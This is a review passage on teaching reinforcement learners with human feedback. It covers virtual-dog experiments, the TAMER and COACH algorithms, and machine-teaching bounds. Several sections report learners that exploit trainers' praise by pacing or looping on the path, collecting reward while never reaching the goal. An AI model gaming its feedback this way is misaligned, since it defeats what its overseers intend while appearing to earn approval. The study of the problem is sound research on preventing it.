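The experiments used a square of nine tiles. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, without stepping on the four garden tiles. The shortest correct route takes four moves. The dog can also walk a six-move loop, going up twice, right once, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. A trainer who labels each move gives four "goods" on this loop, including one for leaving the garden, and two "bads". If each "good" counts as +1 and each "bad" as −1, the dog gains 2 each time round.

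All the participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

| Experiment | People | Whom they taught | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 dogs, each making one move | 36 people's feedback contained a loop that pays |
| 1b | 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 people |
| 2a | 37 | One dog, scripted to improve over a week | The loop paid 0.67 on average on day 8 |
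| 2b | 41 | One dog, perfect from day 5 to day 11 | The loop paid 0.19 on day 12, not clearly above 0 |
| 3a | 180 | Six learning programs, 20 per cent random moves | Only action-signalling learners reliably learned the whole task |
| 3b | 180 | The same programs, no random moves | Same result |
| 3c | 180 | The programs of 3a, shown as a small boy | Same result |

In Experiment 1a, people rated each move on a slider running from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. Ho and colleagues also asked what trade-offs a dog would accept, such as two scoldings for three praises. They counted a person as producing a rewarding loop through the garden only if that person's answers implied that the dog would find it worthwhile. The count therefore doesn't assume that a shock exactly cancels out a few treats. On the slider's scale, the six-move loop's total reward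 averaged 1.20.

The feedback fell into two main patterns. Fifteen people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, much as the action-signalling model predicts. Another sixteen praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. Neither model had predicted this "state training", which gives a reward-maximising dog a reason to walk back and forth on the path. The other eight fell into smaller groups. Eleven of the sixteen state trainers mentioned the house when they described the task, so most of them had understood the goal.

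A trainer might start with generous praise and withdraw it once the dog has learned, which would eventually remove the loops. Experiment 2 tested this with a dog whose improvement didn't depend on the feedback, though the participants believed it did. They did reduce their praise as the dog improved. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of Experiment 2a, reports that the six-move loop still gave the dog a net gain on the last day under the feedback of 24 of 37 people. In the longer Experiment 2b, the average gain from the loop was close to zero after seven perfect days, but people still gave about 0.43 for each correct step on the way to the house. Other loops, such as pacing on the path, may still have given a net gain, but the experiment didn't test them.

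Experiment 3 used six programs that really learned. Four of them maximised reward. Two of these learned by trial and error with a version of Q-learning, and the other two knew the map and planned ahead. In each pair, one program started with neutral expectations and the other with optimistic ones. The remaining two programs were action-signalling learners. Each person taught one program for ten "days" of at most ten moves and expected a bonus that depended on how well the program performed alone afterwards.

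All six learners learned to stay on the path, and the two action-signalling learners also learned to go into the house. The reward-maximising ones mostly stayed outside and collected praise. Programs that were better at maximising reward tended to be worse at learning what they were taught, and those that planned ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error.

The trainers hardly reacted. If they had noticed that a dog was exploiting their praise, they could have praised it less or punished backward steps more heavily. In Experiment 3a, praise for steps along the path was about the same for both kinds of learner, though the planners, which exploited it best, got slightly more than the trial-and-error learners. In Experiment 3b, the reward-maximising learners got relatively more praise for steps near the house, which makes pacing there more rewarding. Experiment 3c found no detectable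 difference. Trainers had at most a hundred moves to find out what a learner was doing, and they might adapt in a longer course. In these short experiments, watching and correcting, the fourth premise of the argument, didn't make up for a learner that took praise to mean something other than what the trainer meant.

Ho and colleagues' simulations show that reward-maximising learners could have learned the task in ten days. They ran 1,000 simulated trainers for each pairing of a program with one of two fixed feedback styles. Praising every correct move worked mainly for the action-signalling learners. Giving a large reward only for entering the house, and punishing steps into the garden or backwards, taught all six programs. Trainers could have used the second style because they knew that the learner maximised reward, or because they happened to teach that way, but few did. Ho and colleagues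 add that people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create positive reward cycles too, so knowing about the problem doesn't reliably prevent it.

The experiments show that people don't use feedback purely as incentives, but not that they follow the action-signalling model in detail. State training and the gradual withdrawal of praise don't fit that model.

### Short-sighted learners

Designers of learners for human feedback had mostly dealt with loops by lowering the discount rate. On the five squares, any rate below 0.618 makes leaving better than pacing, and at TAMER's rate of 0 no loop is worthwhile anywhere. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) claim in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that learning from human reward is much easier to design when the learner is short-sighted. They found that all five other projects they knew of had also made their learners short-sighted, though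 less so than TAMER.

A learner with a discount rate of 0 learns nothing about the earlier squares from praise for the exit alone, so the trainer has to manage its behaviour move by move. Knox, Stone and Breazeal say that far-sighted learners are easier on the trainer when they work. At the time, they believed that Knox and Stone's method of the same year was the first published one to succeed with such a learner.

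Even at a discount rate of 0, the size of the feedback can make a learner abandon an action that the trainer has only ever praised. Suppose a trainer has praised a robot that runs TAMER for staying put with four quick key presses, which add up to a score of 4, and for moving forward with two. The robot then stays put again, and the trainer praises it with a single press. Since TAMER corrects its predictions towards each new score, its prediction for staying falls from 4 towards 1. Once that prediction drops below 2, the robot moves forward instead.

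### Praise as a comparison

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, produced this kind of unlearning in a real robot. They attribute it to the assumption, built into TAMER and several later programs, that people judge an action the same way whatever the learner has been doing. They propose that "good" means "better than what you usually do".

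To test the assumption, they asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles. They told each person that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task and showed what each of these looked like. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds, then took the detour in the third, whatever its description. Everyone therefore saw the same first step in the third round, which they rated from -50 to 50.

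| What the dog had done before | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green (bad) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Taken the detour (alright) | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Taken the shortest route (good) | -10.8 | -18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't, whereas a fixed label would be the same in all three rows. The difference between the first row and the other two is statistically solid, though the mean in the first row is only just distinguishable from zero. MacGlashan and colleagues don't give the number of participants. The other two rows fit the proposal less well. If praise measured improvement exactly, repeating the detour would get about 0 and falling back to it from the shortest route would be punished, but people punished the repeat at least as hard as the fallback.

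MacGlashan and colleagues model such a judgement by the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose that, in the example of the five squares with a reward of 1 at the door and a discount rate of 0.9, the learner already goes right on the first four squares. If it leaves square five half the time, the advantage of leaving is 0.16. The advantage falls to 0.02 when it leaves nine times out of ten, and to 0 when it always leaves. The advantage of stepping back is always negative, and is -0.19 when the learner always leaves. A trainer who judged actions by their advantage would gradually stop praising a learned action but would still punish a lapse. The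 trainer would also praise a mediocre action while the learner usually did something worse, and punish the same action once the learner usually did something better.

In Ho and colleagues' Experiment 2, people praised the dog less as it improved, as they would if their feedback were an advantage. But after seven perfect days, when the advantage of a correct step would be 0, their praise was still well above 0. The decline is also weak evidence, because a tired trainer praises less too. People's feedback seems to lie somewhere between a label and an advantage.

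### How COACH learns

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic algorithm one part, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, scores them. In COACH the trainer takes the critic's place. The program has adjustable numbers $\theta$ that set the probability of each action, and after feedback $f$ it changes them by

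$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}\,f$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the chosen action more likely. Praise moves the numbers that way, and blame moves them the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability makes up for the fact that the learner tries common actions more often.

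Suppose the learner on square five has a single number $\theta$, and goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where that probability is 0.5, with a step size of 1. One "good" for going right raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, and another raises the probability to 0.71. A "bad" for going left would have had the same effect as the first "good", and silence leaves $\theta$ unchanged. COACH doesn't store a score for the action as TAMER does, so weaker praise still makes the action a little more likely, whereas in TAMER it would lower the score.

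If the trainer's feedback on average equals the advantage, or differs from the Q-value by the same amount for every action in the state, this update moves the learner towards a policy that no small change can improve. To give such feedback exactly, a trainer would have to see the learner's policy, but in practice the trainer estimates it by watching the learner. If the learner reads praise as a comparison, the trainer therefore needs to know how the learner behaves, but nothing about its algorithm.

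For tasks that run too fast for a key press per action, COACH applies the feedback to what the learner was doing 0.2 seconds earlier and gives less credit to the actions before that. The trainer can choose between faster and slower fading of this credit. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose between five movements every 33 milliseconds. With ordinary feedback of 1 or -1, the credit for earlier actions halved about every half-second. With a special reward of 4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

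The trainer taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. It learned to approach a pink ball when far away and back off when near, to hide from the ball, to follow it, to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and to drive to the cylinder. The trainer taught the last one with a method from animal training. The robot already followed the ball, so the trainer used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and then gave the special reward. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours, but it forgot parts of what it had learned while the trainer worked on the next part, and it failed at the two behaviours that had to be built up from pieces.

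These tests show that the method can work on noisy camera input. They provide little evidence about how well it works with trainers who know little, because the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and used techniques that the algorithm was built to support.

### Which kinds of feedback COACH can learn from

Not everyone gives feedback in the form of an advantage, so it matters how COACH handles other kinds. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed three kinds of feedback in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*: the environment reward for the latest move, a label of 1 if the action matches the trainer's target and 0 otherwise, and the advantage.

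They found that the original COACH should work with advantage feedback but can settle on a poor policy with the other two. COACH has no discount rate, so it weights later rewards the same as immediate ones. In their example, a learner can go right for an immediate reward of 10, or left for a reward of 4 and then 10. With a discount rate below 0.6, going right is better, but COACH goes left.

Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ of an episode by $\gamma^t$ and keeps full credit for all earlier actions in the episode. They prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback, though with environment reward it is only guaranteed to reach a policy that small changes can't improve or a point where progress can stall. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three, while TAMER failed with environment reward and had difficulty with the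 advantage.

The five squares show a gap in the proof for labels. The proof assumes that a learner following the trainer's target collects a 1 at every step for ever, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, so any departure from the target loses something. But in a task that ends at a goal, the target policy collects only a few labels before the episode stops. Labels of 1 for right and 0 for left are the same feedback that made the reward-maximising learner pace. With a discount rate of 0.9, E-COACH moves towards pacing, which earns 6.55 points, and away from walking out, which earns 4.10. The assumption would hold if the learner kept receiving 1 at every step after leaving. The good results on the grid don't rule out this problem in other tasks, because whether a loop earns more than reaching the goal depends on the discount rate and on how the episode ends.

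The trouble comes from COACH's record of earlier actions. If COACH credited each key press only to the action that caused it, a label of 1 for leaving and 0 for stepping back would make leaving more likely, and the learner would gain nothing by looping. Because COACH also credits earlier actions, the step back from square five receives part of the praise for the return, and the label becomes a reward to accumulate. The speed at which the record fades then acts as the discount rate. Advantage feedback avoids this problem because the advantages of the learner's future actions average out to zero, so the record adds noise but no false incentive.

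### The designer's share

In Experiment 3 of Ho and colleagues, the trainers all knew equally little about the learner and gave much the same feedback whichever program they had, but whether they succeeded depended on the program. Its designer had decided before the lesson how a "good" would change the numbers inside it. The designer makes up for what the trainer doesn't know about the learner by building in an interpretation of feedback that fits how people judge.

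To do this, the designer has to know quite a lot about people, including what a trainer means by silence. In TAMER, COACH and the action-signalling model, silence means nothing, but a trainer who praises every correct move and never scolds uses it to mean "wrong". SABL, an earlier program that MacGlashan and colleagues describe, includes adjustable estimates of how often a trainer gives explicit praise or blame. The designer also has to decide how late a key press may be, whether weaker praise means a worse action, and whether praise for one step is evidence about the next.

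A learner's assumptions about the task can also mislead it. One of the two action-signalling learners in Experiment 3 began by assuming that the trainer liked some tiles and disliked others. In the two versions with dogs, people taught this learner more slowly than the other, because it first took the path tiles to be good in themselves and had to learn that only the house was.

No single interpretation of "good" and "bad" fits every trainer. In Experiment 1a, 16 of the 39 people used state training, which gives a learner that reads feedback as labels a "good" for both directions along the path, so the learner can't tell which is correct. The action-signalling learners in Experiment 3 succeeded anyway, which suggests that people separate the two directions well enough when they teach a single learner over time. Trainers could instead be told to give feedback as incentives, which taught all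 six programs in the simulations, but every new trainer would have to learn to do this and keep doing it. Designers have to rely on evidence about how people judge that comes mostly from small grid tasks with virtual dogs.

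## What knowledge of the learner is worth in theory

The trainers in the experiments so far did not know the learner's algorithm. How much this slowed their teaching depends on how fast a teacher who knew everything about the learner could have taught it. Researchers in *machine teaching*, a branch of learning theory, work this out mathematically. They assume the teacher already knows what the learner should learn, and they look for the shortest sequence of lessons that teaches it.

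### Two examples on a line

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) begins with a learner that has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above the cut-off are labelled positive, and numbers below it negative. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the learner has to place it to within 0.001. If it receives labelled numbers at random, it needs about 1,000 of them, because the gap around the cut-off shrinks roughly in proportion to one over their number. If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it needs only about 10, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, 0.2995 as a negative and 0.3005 as a positive. For a precision of one millionth, the learner needs about a million random examples or 20 questions, but the teacher still needs only two examples. The *teaching dimension* of the task, which is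 the fewest examples any teacher could use, is therefore two.

This teacher has to know very little about the learner. The two examples work on any learner that never contradicts an example it has seen. Other tasks require more. Suppose the learner fits a straight line through the origin, and the teacher wants it to learn a slope of 1. Many such learners pull their estimates towards 0 on purpose, so as not to overreact to noisy data. After seeing a single point $(x, y)$, such a learner settles on a slope of

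$$\frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. A teacher who believes that $\lambda$ is 1 shows the point (1, 2). It lies off the true line, but it produces the right slope, since 2/(1 + 1) is 1. If $\lambda$ is really 2, the learner ends up with a slope of 2/3, and the teacher won't notice without checking.

Zhu and colleagues sort learners by how much the teacher knows about them. With a *white-box* learner (they say "clearbox") the teacher knows the whole learning rule, including settings such as $\lambda$. With a *grey-box* learner the teacher knows part of it, perhaps the kind of rule but not the value of $\lambda$. With a *black-box* learner the teacher doesn't know the rule and sees only how well the lessons worked. Other researchers use the terms more loosely. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions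 when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, call a learner black-box if the teacher lacks the exact update rule, even though the teacher, unlike the Tetris trainers, can read the learner's Q-values.

### Teaching a Q-learner by reward

*The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to Q-learning, with rewards in place of examples. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it explores by picking one of the others at random. Teaching ends as soon as the target policy's action has the highest Q-value in every state, even if the Q-values themselves are still wrong. The teaching dimension is now the average number of steps that the best teacher needs for the hardest combination of task, target policy and starting Q-values.

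Each step changes one entry in the table, and the teacher can always find a reward that moves the latest action to the top or bottom of its state's ranking or leaves it where it was. Suppose a learner with a step size of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.9 values left at 1 and right at 0. It has just gone right, into a state whose best action is worth 2. The teacher wants right to rank first, with a value of 1.1. The Q-learning rule sets the new value to 0.1 × (reward + 0.9 × 2), so the reward has to be 9.2. If the step size were 0.5, a reward of 0.4 would have the same effect. A teacher who wrongly assumed a step size of 0.5 would give 0.4, and the value of right would rise only to 0.22.

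Zhang and colleagues distinguish four levels of teacher by how much the teacher controls besides the reward. The table gives the teaching dimension at each level. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions in each state and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. $D$ is the number of moves on the shortest route to the hardest state to reach. $p$ is the smallest nonzero probability that an action leads to a particular next state.

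| Level | What the teacher controls | Teaching dimension | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reward, the learner's action and the next state | $S$ | 10 |
| 2 | The reward and the next state | $S(A-1)$ | 30 |
| 3 | The reward, and which of the possible next states follows | about $SAH\left(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^D$ | about 1,355 |
| 4 | The reward only | about $SAH\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)p}\right)^D$ | about 43,350 |

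The example has 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 20 steps, a distance of 5, an exploration rate of 0.1 and, for level 4, a $p$ of 0.5. The formulas for levels 1 and 2 are exact, but those for levels 3 and 4 leave out constant factors, so their values are only rough estimates.

A level 1 teacher needs one step per state. The teacher puts the learner in a state it hasn't learned yet, makes it take the target action and gives a reward large enough to rank that action first. No teacher can use fewer steps, because each step changes the ranking of actions in only one state.

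At level 2 the learner chooses its own actions, so the teacher may have to correct the wrong ones one at a time. In the worst case the target action starts at the bottom of the ranking. If the learner never explores, it takes its top-ranked action on each visit, and the teacher gives a reward low enough to send that action to the bottom. After $A-1$ visits every other action ranks below the target. Each of the five squares has two moves, so each needs at most one visit, which matches the maximum of five corrections the trainer gave there.

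Zhang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, teaching a state with four actions takes three visits on average at any exploration rate, because two effects of exploration cancel exactly. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the learner has a 1 in 30 chance of trying the target action by luck on any visit before the teaching there is complete, and the teacher can then promote it at once. But after the first correction, the learner may also waste a visit by trying an action that the teacher has already demoted.

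### Getting the learner to the right place

Teachers at levels 3 and 4 can't place the learner directly in a state, so they have to lead it there before they can teach anything in that state. This is why the number of steps rises from 30 to more than 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues use a task they call the "peacock" to show how long it can take to get a learner to the states it must be taught. The map has a neck of $D$ states in a row, which leads to a tail of separate states that the learner can't reach any other way. One action leads forward along the neck, and every other action sends the learner to a dead end until the episode ends. Even a learner that already prefers the forward action sometimes explores, so it gets through the neck with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^D$. In the example that is 0.59, so one visit to the tail takes about 1.7 episodes of 20 steps on average, and every state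 in the tail needs three visits. If the forward action works only half the time and the teacher can't intervene, the probability drops to 0.018, and one visit takes about 54 episodes.

Their method, NavTeach, teaches one state at a time. The teacher finds the shortest route from the start to every state. Before teaching the target action in a state, the teacher rewards the learner for the moves that lead there, even where these differ from the target policy. Once the learner arrives often enough, the teacher teaches the target action there and goes on to another state. Because a new route could undo earlier lessons, NavTeach completes the far end of each branch before the states that lead to it, so no later route runs through a state that the learner has already mastered. When the learner strays, the teacher gives a reward that leaves the Q-value unchanged.

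With constant factors included, NavTeach needs at most about 1,930 steps in the example at level 3. The peacock with the same numbers needs at least about 400 steps, even with the best teacher. The formula in the table gives a value between these two bounds.

Chuang and colleagues give a smaller task that requires the same detour. Four tiles lie in a row with a door at the right-hand end, and a virtual dog that starts next to the door must learn to head for it from every tile. If the trainer only praised moves towards the door, the dog would keep leaving and would hardly ever see the other three tiles. A fully informed teacher first makes the dog go left, away from the door, and then turns it round tile by tile. Chuang and colleagues used a program to search for the best strategy, and the one it found took 11 steps on average. The program only approximates the optimum, so the true minimum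 could be a little lower.

A learner needs exploration to discover better actions in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with an informed teacher, exploration mostly takes it off the route. If the learner in the example never explored, the level 3 figure would fall from 1,355 to 800 and the level 4 figure from 43,350 to 25,600. This is an advantage for learners like TAMER, which makes no random moves.

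Even with full knowledge of the learner, a teacher can find it hard to compute the shortest course. Zhang and colleagues prove that at level 3, computing the shortest course for a particular task is at least as hard as finding the shortest tour in a version of the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows a fast method. A teacher can use NavTeach without solving that problem, but the teaching will sometimes take longer than necessary.

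### Learning alone, teaching by reward and teaching by demonstration

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning alone takes the most experience, teaching by reward takes less and teaching by demonstration takes the least. Learning alone needs on the order of $H^3SA/\delta^2$ iterations, a figure they take from earlier work on an efficient version of Q-learning. Here $\delta$ is how far the learner's total reward per episode may fall short of the best possible. A teacher who uses rewards needs on the order of $HSA$, which is smaller by a factor of $H^2$, or 400 in the example. Such a teacher can also succeed with a plain Q-learner that never explores and might never find the best policy on its own.

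This comparison assumes that the learner has a reasonable chance of reaching every state. Otherwise the exponential term dominates the bound, and teaching by reward can need more experience than learning alone. If the hardest state in the level 4 example were eight moves away instead of five, the bound for teaching would be about 476,000, while the formula for learning alone gives 320,000 for a tolerance $\delta$ of 1. Teaching can need more because the teacher in this theory has to get every state right, whereas a learner on its own can ignore a state that it almost never reaches, since that state hardly affects its score.

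A demonstrator shows the right action, so the learner doesn't have to try the wrong ones, and the number of actions $A$ drops out of the formula. If the demonstrator can start from any state, $S$ demonstrated actions are enough. If the demonstrations have to follow the rules of the task, the figure is on the order of $SH^2/\delta$, which isn't always smaller than the $HSA$ for teaching by reward. With the example's numbers and a tolerance $\delta$ of 1, it is 4,000, against 800 for reward. The formulas support the claimed order only when there are many actions, as in Tetris. They also use different standards, since the demonstrator only has to get the learner close to the best total reward.

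### What these teachers have that a trainer lacks

Even the level 4 teacher can read the learner's Q-table, knows its update rule and can give rewards of any size. A trainer with a "good" key and a "bad" key has none of these advantages. The bounds therefore give only a minimum for how long such a trainer needs, because a trainer who knows less can't beat the best informed teacher of the same learner in the worst case.

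Limits on the size of rewards matter a great deal. Take the learner that values left at 1 and right at 0, and suppose the teacher can give a reward of at most 1. If the learner goes right every time and the next state keeps its value of 2, the value of right rises to 0.28, 0.53, 0.76, 0.96 and then 1.15, so the teacher needs five steps to do what a reward of 9.2 does in one. If the learner had a discount rate of 0, the value of right would approach 1 but never pass it, and the teacher would have to lower the value of left instead. Zhang and colleagues leave limited rewards to future work. They extend their results to Sarsa, the relative of Q-learning from which Knox and Stone derived TAMER, and find that a state may need up to twice as many visits. The question is open for actor-critic learners, the family that includes COACH.

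In some tasks, though, knowledge of the learner doesn't speed up teaching. Suppose the learner on the five squares has a discount rate of 0, starts with equal scores, never explores and goes left whenever two scores tie. A trainer who knows only to press "bad" after every left move teaches it the whole policy in 12 moves. The learner then takes two more to walk out of the door, which makes the 14 counted earlier. The best-informed teacher who controls only the reward also needs 12, because the learner can't move right from a square until the teacher has lowered its score for left on that square, so no other order of teaching is faster.

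This learner starts in a different place from the dog by the door. On the five squares, the route to the door passes through every state that needs a lesson. The dog starts at the end of the route, so its teacher has to plan a detour and know when the dog is ready to turn round. Seeing the dog's Q-values helps the teacher do both.

### Equal difficulty for a teacher who knows everything

Chuang and colleagues prove that a fully informed teacher needs the same number of steps for every learner in the Q-learning family, whatever its step size and discount rate, provided that the learners start with the same ranking of actions in each state and explore equally often.

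The proof starts with a teacher who uses the best strategy for learner 1 and a second teacher who trains learner 2, which has a different step size and discount rate. Whenever the first teacher's reward moves an action to some place in learner 1's ranking, the second teacher chooses a reward that moves the same action to the same place in learner 2's ranking. The rankings stay identical, so with the same random outcomes the learners take the same actions and reach the target policy at the same step.

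The two learners need very different rewards, so the teacher has to know the learner to choose the reward. In the earlier example, a learner with a step size of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.9 needed a reward of 9.2 for right to reach 1.1, while a learner with a step size of 0.9 and a discount rate of 0 needs 1.22. If the teacher gave 1.22 to the first learner, right would reach only 0.30 and stay below left.

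A teacher who can give rewards of any size needs less knowledge of the learner. In the example, a reward of 200 would raise the value of right above that of left for any step size of at least 0.01 and any discount rate. But if the discount rate is above 0, the inflated value spreads to any state from which the learner can reach this one, and the teacher needs large rewards to control the learner there too. A person giving feedback with a slider or two keys can't give such large rewards.

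The family includes learners with a discount rate of 0, and Chuang and colleagues show that it also includes a version of the action-signalling learner, which treats feedback as a label. In theory, then, a learner that accumulates rewards is no harder to teach than one that reads "good" as "correct". But the people in their experiment taught some of these learners about twice as successfully as others. The theorem assumes a teacher who can always find the matching reward, and people can't always do this.

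### What a teacher loses without knowledge

An *offline* teacher plans all the lessons in advance and doesn't look at the results. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) report that earlier work on black-box learners often found that an offline teacher with limited knowledge can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. They studied what happens when the teacher's knowledge is only somewhat wrong.

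The learner sorts images into two classes. It keeps a score for each rule it might adopt, and every example that contradicts a rule cuts that rule's score by a fraction $\eta$, the learning rate. The learner then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. The teacher chooses the smallest set of examples that should bring the learner's error below a target.

The results worsen gradually if the teacher misjudges the starting scores. If the teacher's estimates are off by up to 20 per cent in either direction, the learner's error is at most 1.5 times the target, and the teacher shows no more examples than a fully informed teacher would need for a target two-thirds as large. Similar guarantees hold when the teacher has labels for only some of the images, or is slightly wrong about the features that the learner uses. These further guarantees require that the data not depend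 on a few rare, decisive examples, and that small changes to an image not change the labels that many of the rules give it.

The learning rate is different, because for any error in it Devidze and colleagues can construct tasks in which the learner ends up no better than a coin toss, and others in which the teacher uses far more examples than necessary. Suppose, for example, that the teacher believes the learning rate is 0.5 and wants to cut a wrong rule's score to a thousandth of its starting value. At that rate, ten contradicting examples would be enough. If the rate is really 0.1, the rule still has 35 per cent of its score after ten examples, and the teacher would have needed 66. A teacher who believes the rate is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 would give 66 examples instead of ten.

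Devidze and colleagues tested this in simulation on 160 images of moths and butterflies, with 67 candidate rules. Teaching held up well under every kind of error except a wrong learning rate. Most of the damage came from the teacher stopping at the wrong time, so they suggest measuring the learner's actual progress and stopping when it is good enough. A trainer who watches the learner does this without estimating its learning rate. This supports the fourth premise of the argument for ignorant trainers, that someone who watches and corrects doesn't need to predict the learner.

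A teacher can also learn about the learner by testing it. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2018) study a teacher who can't see the learner's weights and describes each example by different features than the learner does. The teacher knows what kind of model the learner uses and how it corrects its errors, so in Zhu and colleagues' terms the learner is a grey box. At intervals the teacher gives the learner an exam, a few questions that it answers without learning from them.

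If the learner replies with a number, such as a predicted price or a probability, the teacher can reconstruct its weights exactly, expressed in the teacher's own representation. A linear model with $d$ weights takes $d$ questions, because each answer gives one equation in $d$ unknowns. If the learner answers 0 whenever its score is negative, $2d$ questions are enough. The teacher can then choose examples almost as if it could see the weights, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The teacher doesn't need to know the learning rate in advance, because it can work it out by questioning the learner before and after a single example.

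Yes-or-no answers contain much less information, so the teacher can only approximate the weights, must know their overall size in advance and must ask a number of questions that grows roughly with $d^2$. In Liu and colleagues' simulations with such answers, the learner still needed far fewer teaching examples than a learner that received random ones. Their charts don't count the exam questions, so they overstate the saving. A person who watches a learner on the five squares also gets this kind of answer, because they see only whether it went left or right.

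Exams are most useful with a learner that changes in ways the teacher can't predict. Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that forgets a little at random after each lesson. Even a teacher who knew its starting weights perfectly would lose track of it unless they kept setting exams.

A designer can also correct a mismatch by changing the learner. In the line-fitting example, the learner with $\lambda = 2$ got a slope of 2/3 because the teacher had assumed a $\lambda$ of 1. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner that knows about this assumption can convert the point (1, 2) into (1, 3) before learning from it, and so get the correct slope of 1. TAMER and COACH similarly build in assumptions about how people give feedback.

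### Which feedback pins down a reward function

A teacher can convey the reward function itself rather than a policy or a rule. The learner then works out its own policy, perhaps in places where nobody has taught it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of feedback for this purpose. In a demonstration, the teacher shows the best route. In a comparison, the teacher says which of two routes is better. In a correction, the teacher improves a route the learner has taken. In an emergency stop, the teacher halts the learner partway, which implies that stopping was better than carrying on.

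In this setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner knows the features but not the weights. Each piece of feedback rules out some weights. Suppose the features are white floor and grey floor. If the teacher prefers a route with three white squares and one grey to a route with two of each, then white must be worth at least as much as grey, leaving aside discounting. That comparison excludes half of the possible pairs of weights. The more weights the feedback rules out, the more precisely it identifies the reward.

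With a budget of five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible reward weights most and emergency stops least. A demonstration shows that the chosen route is at least as good as every alternative, so it excludes many weights at once, while each piece of the other kinds of feedback supplies one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the weights most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can rank any two routes, including two bad ones, which demonstrations never do. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons narrow the weights more than any other kind of feedback, except in degenerate tasks where the extra rankings add nothing. In the same grid, comparisons had nearly caught up with demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries.

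Even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward uncertain if it all comes from one environment. If a grid has no lava, no feedback given there can reveal how bad lava is. Larian and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that first picks the environments where feedback can rule out the most possible reward weights, then picks the feedback within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid world, with 50 layouts of each, ten of them held out for testing. Learners taught this way lost no reward through mistakes in the unseen layouts of one kind, and almost none in those of the other. Learners given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did clearly worse.

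The teacher in these tests knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. The budget counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, although they may not take a person the same time. None of the four kinds of feedback is quite a "good" or "bad" judgement. The emergency stop comes closest, since it is a single verdict on the learner's own behaviour, and in theory it is the weakest of the four. But in the grids with lava, randomly chosen stops taught the learner more than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the learner entered the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they crossed.

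## How well people teach learners they do not understand

Chuang and colleagues asked people who didn't know how a virtual dog learned to teach it to head for the door from any of four tiles. A fully informed teacher needs about 11 steps to do this. The experiment tests the last premise of the argument for ignorant trainers, that someone who watches and corrects the learner doesn't need to predict it. The test is hard because the trainer has to lead the dog away from the door before teaching it to come back.

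### Four tiles and a brain scanner

Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people on Mechanical Turk, paid them two dollars each and asked them to train three dogs in turn. Trainers first had to answer every question correctly in a long quiz about the rules. After every move, the trainer set a slider between -1 and 1, or pressed a button to do nothing. A lesson ended when the dog preferred to go right on all four tiles, or after 40 steps. The experimenters presented the learner's random moves as the dog running towards a squirrel that occasionally appeared.

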